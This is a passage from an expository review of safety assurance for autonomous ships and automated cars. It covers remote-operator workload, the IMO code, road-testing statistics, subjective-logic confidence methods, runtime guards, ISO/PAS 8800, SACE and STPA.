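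*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept" for open water with little traffic. One operator checks each of six ships for about ten minutes every hour. This leaves the operator no spare time and each ship unwatched for 50 minutes, in which it travels ten nautical miles at 12 knots. The hourly check can catch a slow problem such as an overheating engine, but the software has to detect anything faster. If one ship needs half an hour of attention, two others miss their checks unless a colleague steps in. A single storm can also put several ships in difficulty at once, as the San Francisco power cut did with taxis. The review adds that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

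### Experiments on shore operators

In a simulator, supervising three ships is harder work than supervising one, for both experienced navigators and novices. A company setting a safe number of ships per operator would also need to know how often operators intervene too late, but the experiments so far are too small or too short to establish that.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a simulator experiment by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng that varied five conditions. The 32 participants were either gamers or navigators. They monitored one vessel or three for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without decision-support software.

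Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. If the groups were equal, the researchers could compare 16 people with 16 others on each condition, which is enough to detect a large effect. It is too few to tell reliably whether one condition changes the effect of another, for example whether a long quiet period does more harm when there are three vessels to watch. The longer monitoring time was also about half an hour, which Bainbridge thought was the longest people could keep effective watch, while a working shift lasts for hours. The time limits suit small vessels best, because a ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds, and a large one would barely have begun to turn in that time.

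More recent work has used real ships or recordings from them. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in which a captain monitored four vessels on replayed voyage data while wearing an eye tracker and heart and movement sensors. These instruments can show which ship the captain is attending to and when the strain rises. But a recording cannot respond to commands, so the method cannot test whether the captain would have intervened in time.

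*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) studies AI that detects hazards from images and chooses safety manoeuvres. During a live sea trial, five experts overrode a research vessel while imagining that they were a captain responsible for ten ferries. The researchers sorted their comments under situation awareness, clarity of the display, workload and trust. This is a good way to improve a display at an early stage, but it provides no evidence that one captain can supervise ten ferries, because the other nine never required the captain's attention.

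*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* reports what experienced masters said about gaining situation awareness when they take over a ship, and whether the time needed depends on factors such as traffic, weather and fatigue. Their answers can help in choosing realistic simulator scenarios, but should not be used to set the time limit in a safety case, because people are poor judges of their own lapses.

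A more useful experiment would last a full shift, include several ships that can all respond, and put a rare emergency near the end. It should also count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who takes control of one ship at every doubtful moment will miss few emergencies on that ship but will have less attention for the others.

### BOAUT and the limits on leaving the planned path

An autonomous ship may leave its planned path for a good reason, such as avoiding a fishing boat, or because a faulty sensor reports a boat that isn't there. The operator ashore sees the same turn in both cases. York's BOAUT project dealt with "bounding behaviour", or identifying the limits within which a ship stays safe and keeping it inside them.

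*Boundaries of autonomy*, from the University of York, describes a project that defined an operational design domain for a vessel that monitors coastal waters. It reports that the project demonstrated and validated how operators ashore can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time to act. This evidence supports a claim only about that kind of vessel in coastal waters. Another ship operator would have to set the domain's limits again, partly because they depend on how many ships each person supervises.

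An invented example shows why. A ship moves towards rocks at 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots. The operator needs 60 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and order a turn, and the ship needs another 400 metres to turn away. The alarm must therefore sound at least 700 metres from the rocks. If the operator first has to spend three minutes on another ship, the distance grows to 1,600 metres. Near a coast, a ship may spend much of its voyage within 1,600 metres of a hazard, so an alarm set at that distance would produce constant false alarms.

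A limit on deviation also cannot detect a ship that stays on its path when it should have moved aside. That hazard needs a separate safeguard, such as a reliable look-out.

### Who commands a ship with nobody on board

Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, lawyers at Swansea University, examined an imaginary voyage for another York demonstrator. Their container ship, the MV *Albion*, sails from Hull to Plymouth under the control of operators in Swansea, and its own software takes over if contact fails. In *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, the lawyers looked for rules that would obstruct the voyage under the law as it stood in 2021.

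UK law defines a ship's master as the person, other than a pilot, in command of the ship. Soyer and colleagues thought this would cover a remote operator with full command. But the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping (STCW) requires the officer in charge of the watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, and they doubted that a control room on shore qualified. A master is even harder to identify when a ship sails entirely by itself, so they wanted the law to require owners to nominate one. Because several people in a control centre may share responsibility for the same ship, Soyer and colleagues also wanted regulators to define each person's role.

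According to the University of York's *Remote control centres in autonomous shipping*, the study also aimed to define the legal position of seafarers on board and in control centres. Soyer and colleagues concluded that shore staff would need much of a seafarer's knowledge of navigation, as well as technical knowledge of the computers and communications. These staff would have the ordinary rights of UK employees, because rules on working conditions at sea do not suit office work.

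A shipowner is liable if a sailor fails to keep a proper look-out and the ship hits another, because the sailor is the owner's employee. The owner is normally not liable if a remote operator on shore makes the same mistake, because the control centre is an independent contractor, though the centre itself may be liable. Soyer and colleagues call this difference "an indefensible anomaly" and want owners to be liable in both cases. Otherwise, an owner who hires a cheap, understaffed centre may not have to pay for the collisions it causes.

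The *Albion* could not legally have left Hull because byelaws for the Humber required at least two people on board a ship under way. Plymouth required someone to listen to the radio in the wheelhouse. English port law has no general rule requiring a crew, but each port can require one.

Pilots, who guide ships through local waters, are easier to accommodate. UK law does not require them to be on board, so a pilot could also work from shore. Two people in different places could then give the ship commands. Soyer and colleagues want the remote operator to keep ultimate control, so that the operator can step in if, for example, the pilot is drunk.

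### What the IMO code requires

The IMO's code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships and their control centres, and applies to individual remote or autonomous functions even on crewed ships. It does not cover passenger ships, which would exclude most ferries.

The text, published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), keeps one human master responsible for each ship at all times. The master can work ashore if nobody is on board. A government may treat a control centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, which addresses the Swansea lawyers' doubt about the watchkeeping rule.

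A control centre needs a separate certificate and minimum staffing document for each ship it operates, as well as an approved plan for how its staff will share the watches. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. But if a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the government may have to review the assumptions behind the approval. This rule is sensible because an alarm that gives an operator enough time to respond when watching one ship can come too late when they are watching two. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency ends, so a centre with several ships needs other people to watch the rest.

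Remote operators must be at least as qualified as STCW requires, complete extra training in remote operation, and demonstrate what they have learned. However, governments may accept remote work in place of time at sea when operators renew their certificates. An operator could therefore stay certified for years while losing the ship sense that the original certificate was partly meant to prove. EMSA proposes that navigators work partly on board, which would help prevent this.

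Under the code, operators should understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate and override it if necessary. The override must be simple, take effect immediately and work independently of the system it controls. Operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" and have "ample time" to do so, but IMO does not give a figure in seconds. It also calls for watch duties that keep people attentive but does not specify them. A company could copy these words into its manual without knowing whether its operators are alert at four in the morning.

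If the connection fails, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, such as holding its position or anchoring. The company has to define these states in advance, assess their risks and be able to test them. Fallback states give some protection when operators respond slowly, as long as they are safe in the ship's location. Anchoring, for example, could be dangerous in a shipping lane.

Governments can choose whether to apply the new code, but ships must still comply with existing treaties, mainly SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea. IMO plans to collect experience with the code, adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring that version into force on 1 January 2032.

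### Replacing the crew as a safeguard

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue that traditional assurance either assumes that a system behaves predictably or relies heavily on human operators to reduce risk. Neither approach works for an uncrewed ship run by machine learning. According to the preamble to the IMO code, earlier rules assumed at least a minimum crew on board, which supports their point about reliance on operators.

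This reliance can hide how much a crew contributes. Suppose a steering motor fails twice a year and an engineer restarts it within five minutes each time. Those failures may never appear in an accident record, but the same failure on an uncrewed ship could put it aground. A good safety record with a crew is therefore weak evidence that the equipment is reliable enough without one. Removing the crew also removes the mistakes they make, but a developer cannot count that benefit without also counting the loss of their repairs.

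A safety case has to show what will replace the crew in each of their jobs. The middle column below comes from the IMO code, and the last column gives examples of evidence that could support each replacement.

| What a crew does | What the code asks for instead | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smells smoke and finds the fire | Separate means to detect and confirm a fire, and a way to locate it | Trials with smoke covering the cameras |
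| Feels the ship roll too heavily | Sensors that measure the motion and trigger an alert | Tests in rough seas with different cargoes |
| Repairs failed equipment | Backup systems and fallback states | Proof that the backup lasts until a repair team arrives |
| Drops the anchor by hand | Remote or automatic anchoring | Tests after a loss of main power |
| Pulls people from the water | A rescue plan, and equipment that works without a crew | Drills with volunteers who have never seen the ship |

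Fault-detection software such as ALADDIN's could supply part of the third row, but somebody still has to travel to the ship and fix it.

For the software, Barker and colleagues propose adapting functional safety, an established engineering approach that sets a target for each safety function according to the risk. Higher targets require stronger evidence. For a collision-avoidance system that uses machine learning, they would add checks on the data, the training, the resulting decisions and the organisation. They say this evidence would support part of a safety case, not replace one. They work for a safety engineering company, which may benefit if shipowners adopt such methods, but their account of the problem does not depend on the solution they propose.

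They also expect most autonomous vessels to operate in mixed modes for now, with software in charge for part of a voyage and a remote operator for another. The safety case must then identify who or what keeps the look-out at each stage and show that the operator has enough time to take over whenever that changes.

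## Why road testing cannot by itself show that an automated car is safe

A carmaker would have to drive an automated car a very long distance to build a convincing safety record, and that record would apply only to the software used in the test. The carmaker therefore can't rely on road testing to avoid the kind of argument a shipowner has to make, job by job, that something can replace the crew.

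### What TIGARS found with a golf cart

TIGARS, one of York's demonstrator projects, looked for gaps in the safety assurance of automated road vehicles between 2018 and 2020. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The partners included Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and universities in Britain and Japan. Their main test vehicle was a modified golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. A neural network recognised people and vehicles in camera images, while a stereo camera and a lidar measured distances.

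The team tested the cart in a computer simulation and then on rollers in a small room with a picture of a car in front of it. The simulation's timing varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. If an engineer changed the software and saw a different result, they could not be sure the change had caused it.

In the room, the network often classified the picture of the car as a bed, probably because of the white space around it. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close, and one such mistake made it brake to a complete stop. The lidar was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance badly. The simulation had revealed none of these problems.

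The test itself may have caused some of these faults. The room was so small that the team had to scale down the distances, and the cart's cameras were less accurate at close range. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether they could trust even the results they expected.

The project named gaps in several areas:

- **Mathematical verification.** Existing methods could check that tiny changes to one particular image would not change the network's answer. This says little about whether a car recognises pedestrians in general.
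- **Supporting software.** Developers often prepare training data with programs written in Python, which lacked rigorous tools for finding errors without running the program.
- **Simulation.** Developers need evidence that a simulator is realistic enough for the claim they want to support.
- **Redundancy.** It was unclear how far a second sensor or network reduces the trust needed in the first.
- **Security.** A safety case is incomplete without attackers, and ordinary road tests reveal little about them because an attacker can choose the worst moment.
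- **Change after deployment.** A car that is safe on the day of its release also has to stay safe as its software and surroundings change.

Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted developers to start from the whole transport service. A car that stops at the roadside after a fault may be safe, but the service's operator still has to deal with the stranded passengers and the blocked road, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

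### The "4+1" principles

Several of these gaps were still open more than five years later. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines what would bring AI-based systems up to the standard of conventional safety-critical ones. It uses the "4+1" principles of software safety, four about the software and one about confidence in it, all of which are harder to satisfy with machine learning.

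Safety requirements must cover how the software can contribute to hazards. But developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully describe, such as recognising a pedestrian, so they cannot list every requirement. Uber's software, for example, did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

**The requirements must keep their intent as engineers make them more detailed.** "Do not hit pedestrians" might become "detect pedestrians in 99% of test images", and two networks could both score 99% but differ greatly in safety. One might miss each pedestrian in an occasional image and detect them again a fraction of a second later, while the other might miss one pedestrian in 100 in every image until the car hits that person.

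The software must satisfy its requirements. Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary software meets a requirement for every possible input, but for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, they mostly have to rely on testing a sample of inputs.

Engineers must identify and control hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. They know many of the ways ordinary code fails, such as dividing by zero, but few would have predicted that the golf cart's software might mistake a car for a bed.

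The more the software contributes to the risk, the stronger the evidence for its safety has to be. For learned software, there is no agreed way to calculate how much confidence a set of evidence justifies. Burton and Herd (2023) described a significant debate about whether a convincing safety argument is even possible for functions such as camera-based obstacle detection.

Counting collisions on the road seems to avoid much of this because it measures the outcome directly. The carmaker then only has to work out how far the car must drive.

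### How far a car has to drive

Suppose a car must average at least 3.85 million km between collisions, the target in an example by Burton and colleagues. If collisions happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of driving a distance *d* without one is e^(−*d*/*m*), where *m* is the true average distance between collisions.

A car that only just misses the target has an *m* of about 3.85 million km. To reject such a car with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that the car would finish without a collision at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*d*/*m*) to 0.05 gives *d* = *m* × ln 20, or about three times *m*. A car must therefore drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to pass. Burton and colleagues put this distance at 11.6 million km.

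The 95% is how often the test would correctly reject a car at the limit. It is not the probability that a car is safe once it has passed, which also depends on what engineers knew about the car beforehand.

If the car has one collision during the test, the distance rises to about 18.3 million km, and with two it rises to 24.2 million. The test also fails many good cars:

| True average distance between collisions | Chance of driving 11.6 million km without one |
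|---|---|
| 3.85 million km (at the limit) | 5% |
| 7.7 million km (twice as good) | 22% |
| 38.5 million km (ten times as good) | 74% |

A large company can drive this far. Waymo bases its crash-rate claims on 127 million driverless miles, about 18 times the distance. Deaths are much harder to test for because they are rarer. American drivers average very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that demonstrating safety on deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

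The formula also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads customers will drive on. Driving 11.6 million km in Arizona provides almost no evidence about how safely a car drives in snow. If a safety driver was on board, the distance is evidence about the car and the driver together.

### Why every software update weakens the result

The calculation assumes a single collision rate across all 11.6 million km. An update can change that rate, so the kilometres driven before it may not reflect the new version's rate.

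TIGARS gives an example from network security of how retraining can introduce new errors even when overall accuracy improves. The team trained a neural network to recognise attacks on a computer network, then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 items wrong that it had previously got right. These made up nearly half of its total of about 1,700 errors after retraining.

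If a car's pedestrian detector improved in this way, its developers would have good reason to release the new version. But they could not assume it was at least as safe as the old one in every situation. It might fail to recognise children on bicycles, for example, even if the old version had recognised them reliably.

Retraining can also weaken a backup. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a camera network may have been compensating for a particular weakness in the lidar. If the retrained network no longer does so, camera and lidar can fail at the same time, even if the network's average score has improved. They had not observed this in a vehicle, but nothing in their results ruled it out.

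Repeating the whole road test for each update is rarely practical. A company that updates its software every month would need about 1,400 test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, to complete 11.6 million km before the next update.

Some software updates should affect the earlier test evidence less than others. If a company changes only the colours on the passenger's screen, and can show that the screen is separate from the driving software, it can reasonably keep that evidence. But a company that retrains the network that detects pedestrians needs an argument, beyond the test results themselves, for why the kilometres driven before the update are still evidence that the car is safe.

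### When the test results are in doubt

Developers also test components on recorded data, which is much faster than driving. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a component must succeed at least 98% of the time, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. With so many tests, chance alone would shift this figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the component seems to meet the requirement easily.

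The tests compare the component's answers with labels, which are answers that people usually supply. A check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong. A wrong label can hide a failure, because if a labeller and the component both overlook the same pedestrian, the test counts as a pass. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) cautiously assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, in which case the 40,000 tests would contain about 120 hidden failures in addition to the 200 known ones.

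The test data may also differ from the conditions on the road. In the example, the developers estimated that the data was 99.5% representative.

Multiplying the three rates (99.5%, 99.7% and 99.5%) gives 98.71%. Burton and colleagues instead use a method called subjective logic to combine the evidence, and get 98.76%, with a lower bound below the 98% target. The component probably meets the target, but the evidence is not strong enough to claim this with the required confidence. Ten times as many tests would hardly help, because the doubts about the labels and the data would remain.

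### How subjective logic works

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

One success gives a belief of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 0.67. After 998 successes and no failures, belief is 0.998 and uncertainty is 0.002. A simple success rate would be 100% in both cases.

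Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution that gives an expected success rate and a range around it. The expected rate is normally the belief plus half the uncertainty.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) apply this to a network that recognises traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Converting this result into an opinion gives a 95% range of 95.6% to 99.1%. They then allow for calibration, or how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Their belief that the network is well calibrated is 0.995, so they multiply the belief and disbelief about its success rate by 0.995 and add the remainder to the uncertainty. This widens the range to between 94% and 99.4%.

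They apply the same step to how well the test data cover the road conditions in the specification. With 99% coverage, the lower end of the range falls to 91%, and with 90% coverage it falls to 70%. A developer who is slightly too optimistic about coverage could therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

For those three rates, this rule gives an expected success rate of about 99.0%, not the 98.76% in the other example, with a range that starts at about 97.2%. The expected rate is higher than the plain product because the rule counts half of the uncertainty as success. The component misses the target under either rule, but in a closer case the choice of rule could determine whether it passes.

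The example comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024), which uses the method to assess how much confidence such evidence justifies. This is better than asking only whether 99.5% exceeds 98%, but the answer still depends on inputs that may be little more than guesses. The 99.5% for representativeness is much harder to defend than an estimate of how many labels are wrong, which can be checked, because nobody can compare the data with every road the car will ever use.

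*Safe AI* (2022) warns that related methods for quantifying confidence can produce implausible results, and argues that engineers should not rely on them without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well their ranges reflect the real uncertainty. One test would be to calculate ranges for a component before it enters a new city, then count how often its measured performance there falls inside them. Until someone has done this, the method is more useful for finding the weakest piece of evidence than for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

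### What the proposed remedies assume

Burton and colleagues suggest several ways to extend conventional assurance. Each could reduce reliance on road testing, but only if its assumptions hold.

Causal models of the environment describe what makes a situation difficult for the software. For example, low sun causes glare, which hides pedestrians. Suppose a car misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 500 in low sun. It will miss about one in 8,400 in a city where 1% of driving is in low sun, and about one in 3,400 where the share is 10%. A developer who understands the cause can predict this difference without repeating the whole test, and knows which conditions to test more. But the prediction assumes that the model includes every cause that matters. If pedestrians in the new city also wear darker clothes and the model leaves this out, the prediction will be too optimistic.

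Redundant design uses a second component to catch the first one's failures. If two components each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Experiments with conventional software suggest a much smaller benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues report that adding a second, differently designed program typically reduces failures by a factor of ten to 100, which would give one joint failure in 100,000 to one million cases. Different developers make similar mistakes because some cases are hard for everyone. Sensors can also fail together. A camera and a lidar have different weaknesses, but heavy rain can affect both. A safety case therefore needs evidence about how often the redundant components fail together.

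Counter-arguments, which engineers call defeaters, are reasons to doubt a safety case that its authors include in the case and try to answer. Burton and colleagues cite Waymo and Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and others were already developing during TIGARS. A defeater can be evidence against a claim, such as a recording of a missed pedestrian. It can also be a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that the labellers worked from the same blurred images as the software.

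The TIGARS version of the method also proposed measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim as (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*), where *p* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and *q* is the chance if it is false. Suppose 90% of safe cars would pass a review of their paperwork, but so would 80% of unsafe ones. The review scores only 0.06 out of a maximum of 1. The 11.6 million km test scores 0.87 if it is used to distinguish a car ten times better than the target from one that only just misses it. The values of *p* and *q* will often be guesses, but to use the measure, engineers have to ask whether an unsafe car would have produced the same evidence.

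Herd, Kelly and colleagues have extended subjective logic so that unresolved doubts, called defeaters, affect the calculated confidence. This works only for doubts that somebody has raised. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, so they could have raised an important one, but a company has little incentive to record a doubt that it can't answer. An outside reviewer with access to the operators might find more.

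Monitoring cars in service can show whether an update has made them worse. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes using field data to estimate performance separately for different situations, so that good results on clear days do not hide poor ones in fog. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence in the safety argument while the system is running, starting from tests in which a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones.

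Monitoring depends on the car or somebody else detecting the failures. A car that does not detect a pedestrian may drive past within a few centimetres and record nothing unusual. Collisions are easier to count, but people may be hurt in them. If an update halves the average distance between collisions from 3.85 million km, the fleet will average about six collisions in 11.6 million km instead of three. That difference could be chance, so the company might have to record many more collisions to be sure that the update had made the cars less safe. Releasing each update to a few cars first limits the harm but also slows the collection of evidence.

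The UN rules already require manufacturers to report on performance after release. But safety assessment of vehicles in use was still "conceptual, not yet operational" in April 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

Even with the remedies above, developers must choose whether to put the most effort into making the AI itself trustworthy, or to assume that it will fail and build the rest of the system to cope. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for the second approach, which they call "safe use of AI". They think attention has shifted towards the first, "safe AI", as AI has taken over more of each system, and that these priorities should be reversed.

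Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers don't know exactly how a neural network works, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. This is easier for a self-driving car, which has plenty of conventional engineering around its AI, than for a system that consists of little more than a large language model. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to assess the whole deployed system and to require or encourage outside checks, especially in high-risk uses.

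The Tempe crash supports their view. Uber could not have made its software recognise every pedestrian, but it could have left the Volvo's own emergency braking on as a backup, which might well have prevented the collision.

But an outside guard has to detect the danger too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may also need a neural network. In TIGARS, the golf cart's lidar guard had trouble with the blind spot it was supposed to cover. A guard must also leave the car useful. One that stops the car whenever anything comes within 50 metres would be easy to assure but impractical.

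Guards do not remove the need for a lot of testing either. Suppose the main software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the car as a whole must miss no more than one in 100,000. The guard then has to catch at least 99% of the software's misses. By the same statistical rule as before, if the guard caught all of 300 misses, that would support this with 95% confidence. But collecting 300 misses would take about 300,000 encounters with pedestrians, as many as the whole car would have to complete without a miss if engineers tested it directly. Engineers save time only if they can produce realistic misses faster, for instance on a test track.

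A guard's main advantage is that it can be much simpler than the software it checks. If its only job is to brake for a solid object directly ahead, engineers can write clear requirements for it and test it thoroughly. It can also stay the same while the company retrains the main software every month, so more of the old evidence remains valid. This makes "safe use" the better starting point for cars. Developers still have to improve the AI, because a guard that brakes at the last moment can't prevent every crash.

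Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper is two pages long and reports no experiment. Bloomfield also led the TIGARS report, so the two works are not independent support for outside checks.

### Where ISO/PAS 8800 stands

ISO published an international document on this problem, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It covers safety and AI in road vehicles and adds to two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 deals with harm from the limits of sensors and software that are working as designed. According to AcademicJobs' *Simon Burton*, Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, so he knew the document well when he later wrote his paper on the remaining gaps.

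Like York's AMLAS, the document helps a carmaker organise its requirements, data, tests and safety argument for an AI component. But it can't supply the missing evidence, so a carmaker that follows it still has to justify a figure such as 99.5% for representativeness and explain why its old test results apply to new software.

A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement than a full ISO standard, so ISO can publish guidance while a field is still changing. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, which covered automated driving only up to level 2. ISO's rules limit a PAS to six years, so ISO must replace or withdraw this one by the end of 2030.

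## Methods that bring the operator and the organisation into the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 can help a carmaker argue that an AI component is safe, but people will still supervise the car, answer its requests for help and decide how many staff to employ. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues that technical measures alone cannot reduce the remaining risk of such systems to a tolerable level, because that risk also depends on human factors, operating procedures, safety management and regulation.

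Engineers have several methods for bringing the operator and the organisation into a safety case. Most help a team find hazards or record assumptions, and only Wizard of Oz prototyping directly produces evidence of how people behave.

| Method | What the team produces | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | A safety case for a whole autonomous system in its surroundings | The evidence covers only the learned component |
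| STPA | Unsafe actions by people and machines, with their causes | The hazard analysis covers only broken equipment |
| FRAM | A map of how ordinary variations in work can combine | The analysis assumes that people work as the manual describes |
| Paired decision loops | Ways that information passing between a person and a machine can mislead | Nobody examines the interaction until late in the design |
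| Wizard of Oz prototyping | Observations of people using a machine that does not exist yet | Nobody knows how operators will respond |
| Review of assumptions in service | A record of what the design assumes about people, and when to check it | The safety case goes out of date |

### SACE: from the operating context to a safety case

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, from the idea for a system to its safety case. York first issued the guidance in 2022 and revised it in July 2026.

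The team starts by defining what the machine will do by itself, the domain it will work in and the scenarios it will meet. McDermid and colleagues point out that a robot in a retirement home has different hazards from one in a factory, even if the two are physically the same. A team that lists only "doors" in an office robot's domain, with no further detail, could overlook that lidar may not detect a translucent one.

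To find hazards, the team breaks each scenario into steps and looks for the points where the machine makes a decision. The team then compares what is really there with what the machine has detected and works out the result of each option. These rows come from the example of a robot following a planned path.

| Object in the path | Robot detects it | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
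| Yes | Yes | Steer around it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

The guidance treats stopping as a possible hazard, even though it looks like the cautious choice. A taxi company that did this analysis for a dark traffic signal would have to ask what happens if the car waits there for a long time.

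The next step is to define the safe operating concept, a set of requirements for how the whole system must behave to control these hazards. It can include a smaller operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might continue only at low speed. The requirements can also concern people's work. In one example, an insulin pump's alarms "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb ICU nurses from their other tasks". To test this requirement, someone has to find out what other tasks the nurses have and how many alarms they already deal with.

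The team then divides these requirements among the parts of the system and checks that they keep their meaning. If a part uses machine learning, the team can then apply AMLAS to it. The remaining stages cover the design, failures the design could introduce, operation outside the intended domain, and verification.

Operators matter most when the system leaves its operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough, so it repeatedly hands control to its crew and takes it back. The software could keep control after the channel becomes too narrow, or give up control in a wide channel when the crew is not ready. The team has to look for unsafe transitions like these and reduce the risk they pose.

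The guidance also explains why handover goes wrong. It repeats Bainbridge's warnings and adds that people may override a machine that was behaving safely, or be unsure who is in control. It cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. But all of this is in a note, and, as in AMLAS, notes do not add required steps.

A table of typical transitions, which is less cautious than the note, describes switching off the autonomy outside the domain as something that "should be safe". Air France Flight 447 crashed after a handover of this kind. A team that relied on the table without the note could assume that the hazard ends at handover.

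SACE also covers only work done before deployment, on one system at a time, and assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". A taxi company could not use it to decide how many remote staff to have on duty next year. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE's principles for railway systems still at the concept stage.

### STPA, worked on an ambulance alert

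Most older hazard analyses start from a component failure, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals or more training would not have addressed this cause.

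The invented example below applies STPA's four steps to a cardiac arrest alert like the one in Copenhagen. It uses some of the trial's findings.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient dying when prompt help could have saved them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that a patient in cardiac arrest goes without CPR. Another is that no ambulance is free for an urgent call because the service has sent too many to a less urgent one. "The dispatcher ignores the alert" is a possible cause of a hazard, and if the team listed it as the hazard itself, it might never look for the other causes. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, for example that every patient in cardiac arrest must receive CPR promptly.

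The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Managers control the dispatchers' work through staffing, training and the alert's threshold. Dispatchers control the patient's care by instructing the caller and sending an ambulance. They learn about the patient from the caller and the software. No line in the diagram runs directly from the alert to the patient.

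To identify unsafe control actions, the team asks whether it would be dangerous to leave each action out, take it when it is not needed, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

**Causal scenarios.** The team then works out why each unsafe action might happen and what would prevent it.

| Unsafe action by the dispatcher | Possible cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
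| Gives no CPR instructions to a caller whose patient is in arrest | Ignores a correct alert because most earlier ones were false | Tell dispatchers how often alerts are right, and track how they respond |
| Gives the instructions too late | The alert arrives late, while the dispatcher is typing an address | Set a time limit for alerts, and test the display on busy shifts |
| Sends a full cardiac arrest response to a patient who is not in arrest | Treats a false alert as an order | Ask the caller another question first |
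| Stops the instructions too soon | The alert disappears when the caller mistakes gasping for breathing | Keep the alert on screen until the dispatcher clears it |

The absence of an alert can also mislead, as it could in Copenhagen when the software was down. The display should therefore show whether the software is processing the call.

The team must also consider correct actions that have no effect. For example, a dispatcher may give correct instructions to a caller whose phone is in a different room from the patient.

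STPA brings the organisation into the safety case by analysing managers in the same way. One of their unsafe control actions is lowering the alert's threshold without adding staff. They might do this because their monthly report shows how many arrests the software detected but not how long other callers waited. Leveson and Thomas also count regulation, safety culture and incentives as forms of control.

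STPA cannot show which of these scenarios happen, or how often. A good STPA would list every likely reason why the Copenhagen warnings had little effect, but the service would still need observations or a trial to find out which reasons were correct.

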